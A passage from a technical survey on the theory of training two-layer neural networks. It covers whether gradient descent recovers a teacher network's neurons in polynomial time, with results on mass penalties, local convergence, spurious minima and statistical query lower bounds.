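| Chen and Ge | Polynomial of a p-dimensional projection | Averaged first-layer runs, then second layer | Infinite in the main theorem | Order d | Constant | No reflective symmetry; activation changes midway |
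| Mahankali and colleagues | Even quartic of one direction | Projected flow | About d^4.05 | About d^3.1 | Order log d | Error only of order 1/log log d |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sum of r perpendicular even neurons | Flow with weight decay, slightly modified | d³ to poly(d) | d^(3+c) + dr⁴ log d/ε² | r/ε | r between about log²d and log³d; figures for the absolute value |
| Ren and colleagues | σ(1 − ‖x‖) | Clipped flow, three layers | poly(d, 1/ε) | Unlimited | poly(d, 1/ε) | Spherical symmetry; one-number bottleneck |
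| Glasgow and colleagues | One neuron, exponent k* ≥ 4 | Projected flow | d^(13k*) | d^(11k*) | d^((k*−2)/2) | Fixed error; even polynomial activation |

All of these proofs depend on very short training, a single hidden direction or a strong symmetry. The 2026 result handles many directions and training that lasts longer than log d, but its teacher is still highly symmetric, with perpendicular neurons of equal mass and an even activation.

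### Simple teachers that are still missing

Polynomial-time learning is not settled even for targets that depend on only one direction of the input, if the target is a general unknown function and both layers train together. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, analysed this case for an infinite network with unlimited data, with the output weights training 1/κ times as fast as the other weights for a small κ. They assumed that all the Hermite coefficients of the target and the activation are positive. The student learns the constant part of the target in a time of order κ log(1/κ) and the linear part in a time of order √κ log(1/κ).

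For the quadratic part, the analysis could describe only the onset, on a time scale of κ^(1/4). The parts already learned keep affecting the motion, so one can't analyse each degree separately. During the onset, a small fraction of neurons grows a great deal while the others rearrange in a way that preserves what the network has already learned.

The most obvious missing case is a teacher with a few ordinary ReLU neurons in general position. The constant-time approach cannot handle even two ReLU neurons of equal mass, and the proof for the quartic target relies on describing each neuron by a single number. The general theorem of Glasgow and colleagues assumes a symmetry that most such teachers lack.

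But when the output weights are positive, finding the teacher's directions should, as explained earlier, take time of only order log d. That is short enough for a Grönwall bound to give a polynomial width, if the neurons' velocities vary smoothly enough. For a fixed target error, the main missing step is a proof that the infinite network gets below that error within a constant multiple of log d. Chizat and Bach's theorem doesn't prove this, because it gives no convergence rate.

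## Does a wide student end up with the teacher's neurons?

Several of the proofs in the previous section show only that training reduces the loss to a fixed level above zero. To reach zero loss, the student's neurons, which start out pointing in all directions, generally have to gather around the directions of the teacher's few neurons. Theorists have proved that this happens in polynomial time for some networks once the loss is low enough. But for most teachers, no one has proved that training from random weights gets the loss that low unless the student has exponentially many neurons.

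### Why a few points are an awkward target

An infinitely wide student starts as a continuous density of neurons and has to collapse onto the teacher's k points. If the activation is smooth, gradient flow can squeeze this density but never merge two neurons that start in different places. Two neurons at the same point have the same velocity, so they must always have been together. The student can match the teacher exactly only in the limit of infinite time.

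The last part of the gathering also has very little effect on the loss. If the teacher is one ReLU neuron v of length one, a single student neuron of the same length at a small angle θ to v has a loss of about θ²/4. Two student neurons at angle θ on either side of v, with weight vectors that add up to v, have a loss of only about θ³/(6π). At θ = 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the loss is 0.0024 for the single neuron and 0.00005 for the pair. Zhou, Ge and Jin point out the same change from θ² to θ³ for absolute-value neurons in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*. Because of this change, the loss is not shaped like a quadratic bowl around the solution once there are spare neurons.

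A further problem is that several distributions may compute the same function. The ReLU example in the first section needed a negative output weight, but positive weights don't rule this out. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ have length one and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero. Since σ(z) − σ(−z) = z,

σ(v₁·x) + σ(v₂·x) + σ(v₃·x) = σ(−v₁·x) + σ(−v₂·x) + σ(−v₃·x)

A student with neurons in the three opposite directions has zero loss but matches none of the teacher's neurons. Zhou, Ge and Jin avoid this problem by using the absolute value as the activation. They prove that with this activation and positive output weights, every neuron of a zero-loss student points along a teacher neuron, up to sign.

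### A penalty on total mass

Chizat (2019), in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent*, changed the objective so that it favours a few concentrated points:

J(ν) = L(ν) + λ · (total mass of ν)

Here ν describes how much neuron mass lies in each direction, and λ is the strength of the penalty (no longer a temperature). In a ReLU network the total mass is the sum of |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖. Ordinary weight decay has the same effect, because it adds ½λ(aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖²) for each neuron. For a given mass, this is smallest when |aᵢ| = ‖wᵢ‖, where it equals λ|aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖.

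If the weight vectors of the pair of neurons around v add up to v, their total mass is 1/cos θ, whereas a single neuron along v has mass 1. Splitting the neuron into a pair therefore adds about λθ²/2 to the penalty. For angles below about 9λ, this is more than the loss of θ³/(6π), so the objective becomes bowl-shaped where the loss alone was nearly flat. The penalty also biases the solution slightly, lowering the best mass for a single neuron along v from 1 to 1 − 2λ.

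The penalty can also remove stray neurons. Without it, the first variation U is zero everywhere at zero loss, so a neuron in the wrong place stays there. With the penalty, neurons with positive output weights descend U + λ. At the minimum of J, U + λ is zero wherever the solution has mass and is nowhere negative. If U + λ is strictly positive everywhere else, small stray neurons shrink toward zero.

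Chizat's non-degeneracy condition guarantees this. It requires J to have a unique minimiser made up of finitely many points. U + λ must be zero only at those points and curve upwards in every direction around each one. Small changes to the points' masses and positions must also affect the output in linearly independent ways. Under this condition, once J falls below a certain threshold, its gap to the minimum shrinks exponentially. Neither the threshold nor the rate depends on the number of neurons or on how they share the mass. Reaching accuracy ε takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), while methods that divide the d-dimensional space into a grid need computation of order ε⁻ᵈ.

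When output weights can have either sign, the rate of exponential convergence is proportional to the penalty strength λ, so convergence is no longer exponential without the penalty. In simulations with 20 input dimensions and a five-neuron teacher, the student converged exponentially whenever λ was positive, and faster for larger λ.

The condition concerns the shape of U at a minimiser that is not known in advance, and Chizat wrote that it was unclear how to check this condition for two-layer networks. The proof also requires a smoother activation than ReLU.

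### The cost of covering every direction

For training to get below the threshold from a fresh start, Chizat's theorem requires every direction to be close to some initial neuron, and the neurons' directions to change slowly compared with their masses. Early progress then comes mostly from the growth of neurons that already point in useful directions, while the rest shrink. The number of steps is polynomial in the problem's characteristics, but the number of neurons is exponential in the dimension.

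One can calculate how rare the useful neurons are. The directions at angle φ from a fixed direction form a smaller sphere of radius sin φ, whose area is proportional to (sin φ)^(d−2). The share of all directions within an angle θ is therefore

∫₀^θ (sin φ)^(d−2) dφ / ∫₀^π (sin φ)^(d−2) dφ

For d = 100 the exponent is 98. At 45 degrees the integrand is 2⁻⁴⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 1 at 90 degrees.

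| | Within 45° | Within 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Share of directions, d = 10 | 0.0075 | 0.059 |
| Share of directions, d = 100 | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Random neurons per neuron in this range, d = 100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁷ |

In 100 dimensions, a student needs about 20 million neurons to have, on average, one within 60 degrees of a given teacher neuron. Even at 45 degrees, the overlap is only 0.71.

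Chizat shows that the exponential number of neurons is unavoidable under the theorem's assumptions. These assumptions are general enough to include minimising an arbitrary smooth function, whose lowest point may lie in a narrow dip that has no effect on neurons elsewhere. A ReLU teacher is much easier to find because it attracts even nearly perpendicular neurons. The covering requirement therefore comes from the theorem's weak assumptions about the teacher and doesn't show that real training needs so many neurons.

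Chizat also looked for a rate without requiring slow movement. If the density of mass stays above some η in every direction where more mass would help, the gap falls at least as fast as 1/√(ηt). But training may thin out the density too quickly for this bound to be useful. Chizat and Bach's theorem has no rate for the same reason.

### ReLU teachers with perpendicular neurons

Akiyama and Suzuki, in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, extended this approach to ReLU. Their teacher has perpendicular neurons with positive output weights, and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. They proved that, for small enough λ and a number of examples polynomial in k and d, a wide student's penalised training loss has a unique minimiser, which consists of exactly k neurons close to the teacher's. The squared errors in these neurons' masses add up to at most order kλ²,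 as do the squared errors in their angles.

The proof constructs a dual certificate, a function of direction

η(w) = average of p(x)σ(w·x) over the training inputs

for some choice of p. It must equal 1 at each teacher direction and lie strictly between −1 and 1 everywhere else. Suppose another distribution produces the same outputs as the teacher. Integrating η against either distribution gives the same number, because the result depends only on the outputs. For the teacher this number is its total mass. For a distribution with any mass elsewhere it is less than that distribution's total mass, so the teacher has the smallest total mass of all.

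Akiyama and Suzuki could work out the certificate explicitly for perpendicular neurons. The three neurons 120 degrees apart have no certificate, because the reversed neurons produce the same outputs with the same total mass. The penalty is therefore the same for both sets and can't be used to identify the teacher either.

Their training result is much weaker than their result about the minimiser. Each neuron's step size is s|a|‖w‖/(a² + ‖w‖²) for a constant s, which prevents output weights from changing sign. The student must cover the sphere and have a width of at least order exp(1/s²)/s. The theorem also requires s to be below λ²/(8C²), where C is an upper bound on the objective during training. With λ = 0.1 and C = 1, 1/s² is more than 640,000, so the width must exceed about 10^278,000, ignoring a constant factor.

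This enormous width serves only to keep neurons near their starting directions until the objective is low. Akiyama and Suzuki suggest that fewer neurons may be enough if the neurons can move to the teacher on their own. Their experiments also suggest this. With five teacher neurons, five input dimensions and 100 examples, a student with 100 neurons learned the teacher, while students with 5 and 10 neurons overfitted.

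### Starting from a low loss

One can avoid the covering requirement by assuming that the loss is already low. Zhou, Ge and Jin did this for the teacher |v₁·x| + … + |v_k·x| with Gaussian inputs, where any two teacher neurons are at least an angle Δ apart. The student has m ≥ k neurons that each contribute ‖wᵢ‖|wᵢ·x|, and there is no penalty. If the teacher neurons have length about one, the loss threshold is a polynomial in Δ and 1/k, with exponents that the theorem leaves unspecified. Below it,

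‖∇L‖ ≥ κL, with κ² of order 1/k

Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least κ²L², so the loss at time t is at most of order k/t. Gradient descent reaches a loss of ε in on the order of k²/ε steps. Neither the threshold nor the number of steps depends on d or the student's width.

The proof assigns each student neuron to the nearest teacher neuron, multiplies its weight vector by its output weight, and adds up the results in each group. Zhou, Ge and Jin call this total the average neuron. They show that when the loss L is small, the average neuron is within a distance of order L^(3/8) of the teacher neuron. This bound restricts only the total, so one student neuron may supply nearly all of it or many may contribute. Different splits give different solutions that are connected to one another.

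Every group must also contain a neuron within an angle of order L^(1/3) of its teacher neuron. The function |v·x| has a crease where v·x = 0 and is linear on either side of it. In a thin strip around this crease, neurons with clearly different directions are almost linear, so they can't reproduce it. If no student neuron is within an angle δ of v, the loss is therefore at least of order δ³.

The separation Δ matters because two teacher neurons that are close together have similar outputs, so errors in their two average neurons can nearly cancel. If the average neurons miss the teacher neurons by e₁, …, e_k, these errors alone produce a mean squared error of at least order (Δ/k)³(‖e₁‖² + … + ‖e_k‖²). With ten teacher neurons, the closest two 0.1 radians apart, the factor (Δ/k)³ is one millionth, so the loss has to be very low before we can infer much about the individual neurons.

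### Positive and negative output weights

When output weights can have either sign, the student can contain pairs of neurons that cancel each other, and the loss alone does not penalize them. Zhou and Ge, in *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, remove such pairs with weight decay, because the pairs add to the penalty without changing the output. Their teacher has ReLU neurons with output weights b₁, …, b_k of either sign. The student also has a trainable constant and linear term, so its neurons can match the teacher's only up to sign.

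Their threshold applies to ζ, the gap between the student's penalised loss and the lowest value that a network of any width could reach. The local theory applies once ζ is at most of order λ^(9/5), with λ below some constant. All the constants depend polynomially on properties of the teacher, including its width k, the separation Δ and the dimension r of the subspace its neurons span. They also depend on the matrix b₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + b_kv_kv_kᵀ, which must have rank r. The rank condition excludes the earlier teacher |z₁| + |z₂| − |p| − |q|, whose matrix is zero.

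Training at a fixed λ reduces the gap until it is of order λ², and the algorithm then halves λ. The threshold for the gap is of order λ^(9/5), which shrinks more slowly than λ², so when λ is small the gap is still below the new threshold. The algorithm can repeat these steps until the loss is arbitrarily low. As the loss goes to zero, every student neuron either lines up with a teacher neuron or vanishes.

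Several student neurons can again share a teacher neuron. The sum of |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖θᵢ² is at most of order ζ/λ, where θᵢ is the angle between student neuron i and the nearest teacher neuron. When ζ is of order λ², a student neuron far from every teacher neuron therefore has mass at most of order λ.

The number of steps is polynomial but could be very large. The step size must be at most of order λ¹²/d³, which is 10⁻³⁰ for λ = 0.01 and d = 100, ignoring constants that depend on the teacher.

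### From random weights to the threshold

These two papers don't show that ordinary gradient descent from random weights ever gets below the threshold. Zhou, Ge and Jin consider choosing the neurons' directions at random and fitting only their lengths, but this takes a number of neurons exponential in d. If one first estimates the subspace spanned by the teacher's neurons and places the student's neurons in it, the exponent is k instead of d. The number of neurons needed is then polynomial in d for a fixed teacher, or for one whose width grows no faster than log d/log log d. But the student's neurons no longer start from ordinary random weights.

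Zhou and Ge find the subspace by training the network. A single large gradient step rotates random neurons into the subspace, and solving a convex problem then fits the output weights. The width is exponential in r, as mentioned in the first section, to ensure that the gradient step leaves a student neuron near each teacher neuron. Earlier methods that freeze the neurons' directions at this point need roughly (1/ε)^r neurons to reach error ε. Zhou and Ge keep training both layers, so the width they need depends only on the teacher. In November 2024, they wrote that nobody had proved convergence for training both layers together between the first steps and the final stage. In 2026, Zhou, Xu and colleagues proved convergence for the whole of training for perpendicular neurons with an even activation, under the restrictions described in the previous section.

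For other teachers, it would be enough to prove that training reaches a fixed error. In Zhou, Ge and Jin's theorem, the error threshold for a teacher with k neurons of fixed lengths and separation doesn't depend on the dimension. Mean-field proofs already reach a fixed error for some targets, but they can't simply be combined with the local theories. For instance, Glasgow and colleagues keep every neuron at length one, while the local theories let neurons grow and shrink. For ReLU neurons in general position, no one has yet proved that training reaches even a fixed error.

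### Extra neurons slow down the final stage

*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) gives a proof that covers the whole of training when the teacher is a single ReLU neuron v. The student has Gaussian inputs, output weights of one and small random initial weights. Its neurons first turn towards v while their weight vectors are still short, then grow together until their sum is close to v, and finally converge to v's direction.

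Earlier work had shown that with one student neuron, the loss after T steps falls like exp(−cT) for some constant c. Xu and Du proved that with two or more, it falls only like 1/T³. The 1/T³ rate is an upper bound on the loss for gradient descent and, with high probability, a lower bound for gradient flow.

Consider again two student neurons at angle θ on either side of v. For most inputs, both are active or both are inactive, and the output depends only on their sum. An error in the sum therefore affects a large share of inputs, and training corrects it exponentially fast. Once the sum equals v, the student is wrong only on inputs that activate one neuron and not the other. The share of such inputs is proportional to θ, and so is the typical error on them. The force that brings the neurons together is the product of the two, which gives

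dθ/dt ≈ −θ²/π

The angle therefore falls like π/t, and the loss, θ³/(6π), falls like π²/(6t³). A single student neuron converges faster because its error is proportional to θ on about half of all inputs. This makes the force proportional to θ, so the loss falls like e⁻ᵗ. The table gives the time each student needs after reaching a loss of 0.001.

| Target loss | One student neuron | Two student neurons |
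|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 7 | 106 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 14 | 1,170 |
| 10⁻¹² | 21 | 11,800 |

The loss still falls exponentially if all the student neurons start out identical or all start out pointing along v, but random initial weights have zero probability of being arranged like this.

Xu and Du's theorem requires initial weight vectors shorter than the teacher neuron by a factor of order m⁴²²⁶, where m is the number of student neurons. For m = 2, this factor is about 10¹²⁷². The requirement is probably an artefact of the proof, since their simulations showed the same 1/T³ decay with initial weights drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1.

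The slowdown is exponential only in that the time to reach a loss of ε grows like ε^(−1/3) instead of log(1/ε). This is still polynomial, so it doesn't rule out a polynomial guarantee. Extra neurons may well be worth the delay for larger teachers, where they help students avoid spurious local minima. A decay of 1/t³ would even be fast enough for Glasgow and Bruna's bound on the gap between finite and infinite networks. But the constant in Xu and Du's upper bound grows like m⁴, so their theorem gives no rate for the infinite network.

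## Do analyses that keep the width finite do better?

Xu and Du's proof follows a fixed number of student neurons, without an infinite-width limit. For teachers with more than one neuron, this approach gives sharper results than mean-field analysis in some special cases, mainly when the teacher has two neurons or its neurons are perpendicular. It also shows how narrow students get stuck. But it has not yet produced a polynomial guarantee for ordinary training when the teacher has several ReLU neurons in general position.

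### Two neurons learning two

The smallest hard case has a teacher σ(v₁·x) + σ(v₂·x), whose weight vectors have length one and are at most 90 degrees apart, and a student of the same form. Li and colleagues proved that the loss has no spurious local minima where both student neurons are nonzero, and they found all the saddles there. At most of these saddles, both student neurons lie on the line through u, the unit vector midway between v₁ and v₂. At the others, the two neurons tilt away from u by equal and opposite amounts, in a direction that does not affect the teacher's output. Li and colleagues could classify the saddles because, when the gradient is zero, the student neurons' components outside the teacher's plane must be parallel, which reduces the problem to three dimensions however large d is.

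They also proved that gradient flow on the population loss converges to (v₁, v₂) or (v₂, v₁) from almost every starting point, so the student recovers the teacher's neurons as well as its function. The theorem does not bound the convergence time, which depends mostly on how long the student stays near one saddle.

At that saddle, both students point along u with the same length. For perpendicular teacher neurons this length is 0.755, and the loss is about 0.089, down from 0.659 for a student with tiny weights. Students that start small reach the saddle in a time that doesn't grow with d. To leave it, they have to separate along the direction of v₁ − v₂. Let z be the gap between them in that direction, r their common length and α the angle between the teacher neurons. While the students are close to u, the gap grows at the rate

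dz/dt = (2 sin(α/2)/π) · z/r

Write μ for the relative growth rate of z at the saddle, which is 0.60 for perpendicular neurons. While the students grow from their initial length r₀ to the saddle length, the gap grows from z₀ to about z₀/r₀^μ. From then on it grows like exp(μt). The time the students need to separate by a fixed amount is therefore

T = (1/μ) log(r₀^μ/z₀)

up to a bounded error, as Li and colleagues proved under some conditions on the starting point. In a random start z₀ is about r₀/√d, so T grows like log d. If the initial weights are Gaussian with a fixed small standard deviation, the formula predicts that T increases by ½ log d, or about 1.2 units for each tenfold increase in dimension. In simulations, the fitted coefficient was between 0.48 and 0.55 instead of ½, and the time from separation to convergence hardly depended on d. The angle has a larger effect. At 10 degrees,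 μ is only 0.056, so the students leave the saddle about ten times more slowly than at 90 degrees.

The proof needs both students to start with a positive component along u and with components of opposite sign along v₁ − v₂, which happens in only one random start in eight. It also needs the initial length r₀ to be small compared with 1/√d, because the students differ in d − 2 irrelevant directions too. Their total gap in those directions starts about √d times as large as z but grows at half the rate. By a rough calculation, this gap is about √(r₀√d) when z reaches order one, which is small only if r₀√d is small.

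Mean-field analysis over a constant time can't separate two equal ReLU neurons, so a separation time of order log d with only two students is an improvement. But bounding the whole of training for nearly all random starts is still an open problem, even for two neurons. The two-student analysis also assumes unlimited data and continuous time.

### Why the students have to interact

Many finite-width analyses simplify the problem by dropping the terms through which students affect one another. What remains is the correlation loss:

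L_corr = −E[g(x)σ(w₁·x)] − … − E[g(x)σ(wₘ·x)]

This is a good approximation while the student's output is small. Each neuron then moves independently of the others, so errors can't spread between neurons and there is no need to prove propagation of chaos.

For ReLU, though, all the students then turn toward the same direction. If the two teacher neurons are perpendicular, a student of length one has a correlation of 0.659 with the teacher's output when it points along one of them, v₁, and 0.755 when it points along their average direction, u. Li and colleagues proved this more generally for k teacher neurons of length one, with the same angle of at most 90 degrees between every pair. Among students of length one, the correlation loss has a unique minimum, where every student points along the teacher's average direction, however many students there are. With two teacher neurons, the result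 holds for angles up to about 127.5 degrees. Training on the full squared loss separates the students because they repel one another once their outputs are no longer small.

For activations of higher degree, the students can separate without repulsion. Suppose teacher and student share an activation that consists of a single Hermite polynomial of degree j. A student w then has correlation (w·v₁)ʲ + (w·v₂)ʲ with the teacher. For perpendicular teacher neurons this gives:

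| Degree j | Student along v₁ | Student along u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |

At degree 3 and above, a student does better by aligning with one teacher neuron. Li and colleagues cite Oko et al. (2024), Şimşek et al. (2025) and Ren, Nichani et al. (2025) as analyses that assume activations with a high information exponent. Other work gets a similar effect for general activations by removing the low-degree parts of the labels before training, which changes the algorithm.

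With such an activation, training seems to need only modest numbers of neurons and examples. If the teacher has k perpendicular neurons of equal mass and the fourth-degree activation from earlier sections, each random student neuron moves towards the teacher neuron with which it happens to be best aligned, up to sign. Covering all k of them then takes about k log k students, or 29 on average for k = 10. The students take a time of order d to find the teacher neurons. One-pass training needs on the order of d³ examples for a single teacher neuron, and probably more for several, because the other neurons' outputs act as noise. These are rough estimates rather than a theorem, but they are far below the d⁵² neurons and d⁴⁴ examples in Glasgow and colleagues' mean-field theorem, which covers only one teacher neuron.

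The estimates depend on the teacher neurons being nearly perpendicular. For the fourth-degree activation, the correlation has a separate peak near each of two teacher neurons only if they are more than 60 degrees apart. At smaller angles the peaks merge into one at u, and the students collapse again. Even at 70 degrees, each peak is about 3 degrees away from its teacher neuron. The correlation loss also cannot divide the mass correctly, since seven students may end up near v₁ and three near v₂. One then has to fit the output weights separately, which is a convex problem.

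### Where wider ReLU students get stuck

Larger ReLU networks can have spurious minima, unlike those with two neurons. Safran and Shamir proved that such minima exist when teacher and student both have between 6 and 20 neurons. Huang and colleagues described the structure of these minima when the teacher neurons are perpendicular. They track only the inner products of student neurons with one another and with teacher neurons. Under gradient flow on the population loss, these inner products follow exact equations that do not involve d.

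In their simulations, the final losses clustered at a few separate levels. Each level corresponds to a number of student neurons that point roughly *opposite* to a teacher neuron. Splitting ReLU into two parts explains why this can happen:

σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

A reversed neuron has the right |z| part and the wrong linear part. Reversing one neuron in an otherwise perfect student changes the output by −v₁·x, which gives a loss of ½. The other neurons can cancel most of this error by leaning towards v₁, and then no force turns the reversed neuron round. Each of the others has to lean by only about a tenth of its length in a network of 20 neurons, but by about 0.4 of its length in a network of six, which disturbs the rest of the output much more. This probably partly explains why students of equal width succeed less often as the teacher grows.

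For a teacher with 17 neurons, Huang and colleagues counted where runs from 10,000 random starts ended. The percentages below omit some runs that ended elsewhere.

| Reversed neurons | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

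One extra student neuron eliminates the minima with one reversed neuron, because it can grow in a direction that lowers the loss. Minima with two or more reversed neurons remain, and some exist only in the wider network. The benefit of a second extra neuron is less certain than it appears from the table. Another tally in the same paper gives success rates of 64.18% for 18 student neurons and 77.50% for 19, also under gradient descent with fixed output weights. When Huang and colleagues trained the output weights as well, the rates were 67.91% and 99.48%.

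They also tried keeping every neuron at a fixed length, as several mean-field proofs do, but this gave no clear improvement. The success rate was 14.12% with 17 students and 58.35% with 18, and the runs with 19 had not converged after 12 million steps.

These results describe the failures of narrow students in far more detail than the infinite-width theorems can. They don't give a width that is always enough, because they rely partly on simulations and on the assumption that the minima have a symmetric form.

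### Some teachers are easier than others

Teachers with perpendicular neurons and equal positive masses are convenient for proofs. Sandbrink and colleagues compared three other kinds. "Spread-out" teachers have weight vectors pointing in directions as different as possible, and half of their output weights are negative. "Random" teachers have Gaussian weight vectors and no biases. "Narrow" teachers have all-positive output weights and weight vectors within 22.5 degrees of a common axis.

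The students had the same number of neurons as the teacher and trained on 10,000 Gaussian inputs. A run counted as a success if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. For ReLU networks, the success rates were:

| Teacher neurons | Input dimension | Spread-out | Random | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
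| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 | 16 | 73% | 63% | 48% |

Each rate comes from 1,500 runs, except in the last row, where only 1,000 finished. With 16 teacher neurons in two dimensions, about a fifth of the runs finished, and at most 10% of those succeeded, whatever the kind of teacher. Extra student neurons do not always make a hard teacher easier to learn. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even students twice as wide as the teacher rarely learned certain teachers.

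The success rate depends on the signs of the teacher's output weights as well as the angles between its weight vectors. When Sandbrink and colleagues gave the spread-out teachers output weights of a single sign, the success rate fell almost to that of the narrow teachers. Mixing the signs of the narrow teachers' output weights helped only slightly. So a teacher is easiest to learn when both its directions and its signs vary, but most of the theorems assume positive output weights.

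Many of the failures have a cause that the theorems exclude. The students here have biases, so the boundary at which a neuron switches on can drift beyond all the training inputs. The neuron is then off for every input or on for every input, and it may stay that way. This happened most often with teachers whose output weights all had the same sign. It can't happen with unlimited Gaussian data, because there are always inputs on both sides of the boundary. Making the output weights learn faster and the biases more slowly raised the success rates considerably.

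One should therefore be careful about applying these rates to the polynomial question. A run that levels off at a loss of 10⁻⁶ counts as a failure here, but a polynomial guarantee requires only a loss below ε. Also, 16 dimensions are too few to show how the required computation grows with d.

### Teachers that grow with the dimension

Another approach lets the teacher's width k and the student's width m grow in proportion to d. Both networks then become infinitely wide in the limit, but the ratios k/d and m/d remain in the answer, so one can see the effect of adding neurons. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, did this for the activation z², minus its average. The teacher's output then depends on its weights only through the matrix

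Z* = (1/k)(v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ)

Each label is a linear measurement of this matrix, and training amounts to recovering it from n labels.

Their calculation gives the number of examples at which recovery becomes exact when the labels have no noise and the penalty on the weights is very small. For a teacher of width 0.3d, a student of the same width needs 0.255d² examples, which is the number of free parameters in a matrix like Z*. The requirement rises with the student's width until it reaches about 0.327d² at a width of about 0.54d, then stays there for all larger widths. In 100 dimensions, a student with 30 neurons needs 2,550 examples, and one with 54 or more needs about 3,270.

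Extra width also speeds up the end of training here, unlike in Xu and Du's problem. With a fixed penalty on the weights, the squared distance to the final matrix falls as 1/t³ if the student is wider than that matrix requires, and as 1/t if it is narrower.

Mean-field theorems give upper bounds with large exponents, so an exact count of examples is a considerable improvement, but this one has serious limitations. The function a quadratic network computes doesn't determine its neurons, because (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² is the same for every perpendicular pair of unit vectors in a given plane. The function also has no part above degree two, so training avoids the long search that makes other teachers hard to learn. The derivation is not fully rigorous, because Martin and colleagues replace the matrices built from the inputs with Gaussian ones and assume that training settles into a steady state, though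 simulations in 100 dimensions agree closely with the predictions. For a teacher with a fixed number of neurons, k/d goes to zero as d grows, and the theory then shows only that the number of examples needed is small compared with d².

*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* covers general activations, for a student that has the same width as the teacher and is trained by one-pass stochastic gradient descent. It describes the distribution of the overlaps between student and teacher neurons instead of tracking each overlap. The student first learns the teacher's linear part, in about d/η steps of size η, and then its quadratic part, in about d²/η steps. At this point the student's weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's and give the same matrix of the form Z*. A quadratic network would then have zero loss, even though no student neuron needs to resemble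 any teacher neuron.

For other activations, the loss stays on a plateau until individual students line up with individual teacher neurons. Let r be the lowest degree above two in the activation's Hermite expansion, which is 4 for ReLU and 3 for tanh. The paper estimates that specialisation takes a number of examples of order

kʳ/(log k)^(r−2)

For a ReLU network with k = d = 100, this is about 5 million examples, ignoring constants. Learning a single teacher neuron of exponent r takes only about d^(r−1) examples. The extra factor of k arises because each student neuron has to pick out one teacher neuron from the combined output of all k.

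Specialisation came sooner in simulations with a fixed step size and widths up to 560. Its timing followed the estimate for training without gradient noise, which grows like k³/log k when r = 4. This is probably because the student keeps correcting its linear and quadratic parts, which suppresses much of the noise.

Specialisation doesn't guarantee that a ReLU student network will fit the teacher. Since ReLU has only even-degree parts beyond the linear one, a student neuron gains equally from aligning with a teacher neuron or with its reverse. Some neurons end up with the wrong sign, and the network gets stuck in minima like those that Huang and colleagues classified. With tanh or ELU activations, all the student neurons end up with the correct sign. For ReLU, a polynomial number of examples appears to be enough to find the teacher's directions up to sign, but an equally wide student network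 with fixed output weights still can't fit the teacher.

These times are estimates checked by simulation, not theorems, and they assume that teacher and student have the same activation. The analyses of two ReLU neurons, of reversed neurons and of quadratic networks also assume matching activations. With the correlation loss, a student with a different activation can still find the teacher's directions if both activations have coefficients of the same sign at the degree that drives the search. But copying the teacher's weights no longer works, so the student has to reproduce the teacher's function with neurons of a different shape. Mean-field analysis has an advantage here because a continuous distribution of neurons can do this, as in Mahankali and colleagues' result for a quartic target.

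## Could any method learn every finite-width teacher in polynomial time?

For most ReLU teachers, nobody has proved that ordinary gradient descent learns them in polynomial time. Better proofs may show that it does, but some teachers may be too hard for gradient descent, or for any algorithm. The answer depends mainly on whether the teacher's width k grows with the input dimension d and whether its output weights can be negative.

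### Learning from averages alone

In the statistical query model, an algorithm receives averages over the data distribution instead of individual examples. In each query, it chooses a function h(x, y) of the input and the label and receives the average of h with an error of up to τ, the tolerance, which may be the worst possible error in that range. Estimating this average from data takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, so a query with tolerance 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples.

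Gradient descent on the squared loss needs only correlational queries, which have the form h(x, y) = q(x)y. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, show this by expanding the gradient with respect to the student's weights:

∇L = E[f(x)∇f(x)] − E[y∇f(x)]

The first average depends only on the student and the input distribution, so computing it requires no labels. Each entry of the second is a correlational query. A lower bound on correlational queries therefore applies to gradient descent on a student of any width, as long as each gradient has an error of order τ. The bound also applies to training with added noise, such as Langevin dynamics, because the noise contains no information about the teacher.

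Stochastic gradient descent falls outside the model because it processes examples one by one. Earlier work had shown that, on a suitably constructed network, it can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. As Goel and colleagues point out, an unconditional lower bound for it would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Reusing examples also lets gradient descent go beyond correlational queries, which are always linear in the label y. After one step on an example (x, y), a neuron's weights contain a multiple of yx, so the next gradient on that example can depend on y nonlinearly.

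### Teachers that queries cannot tell apart

Goel and colleagues construct a large family of teachers that correlational queries can hardly distinguish. Choose s of the d input coordinates. (For ReLU, s must be even, or the neurons cancel completely.) The teacher has one neuron for each way of assigning a plus or minus sign to these coordinates, so k = 2ˢ. A neuron's weights are its signs divided by √s, and its output weight is the product of the signs. For s = 2, the four ReLU neurons add up to

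g(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2

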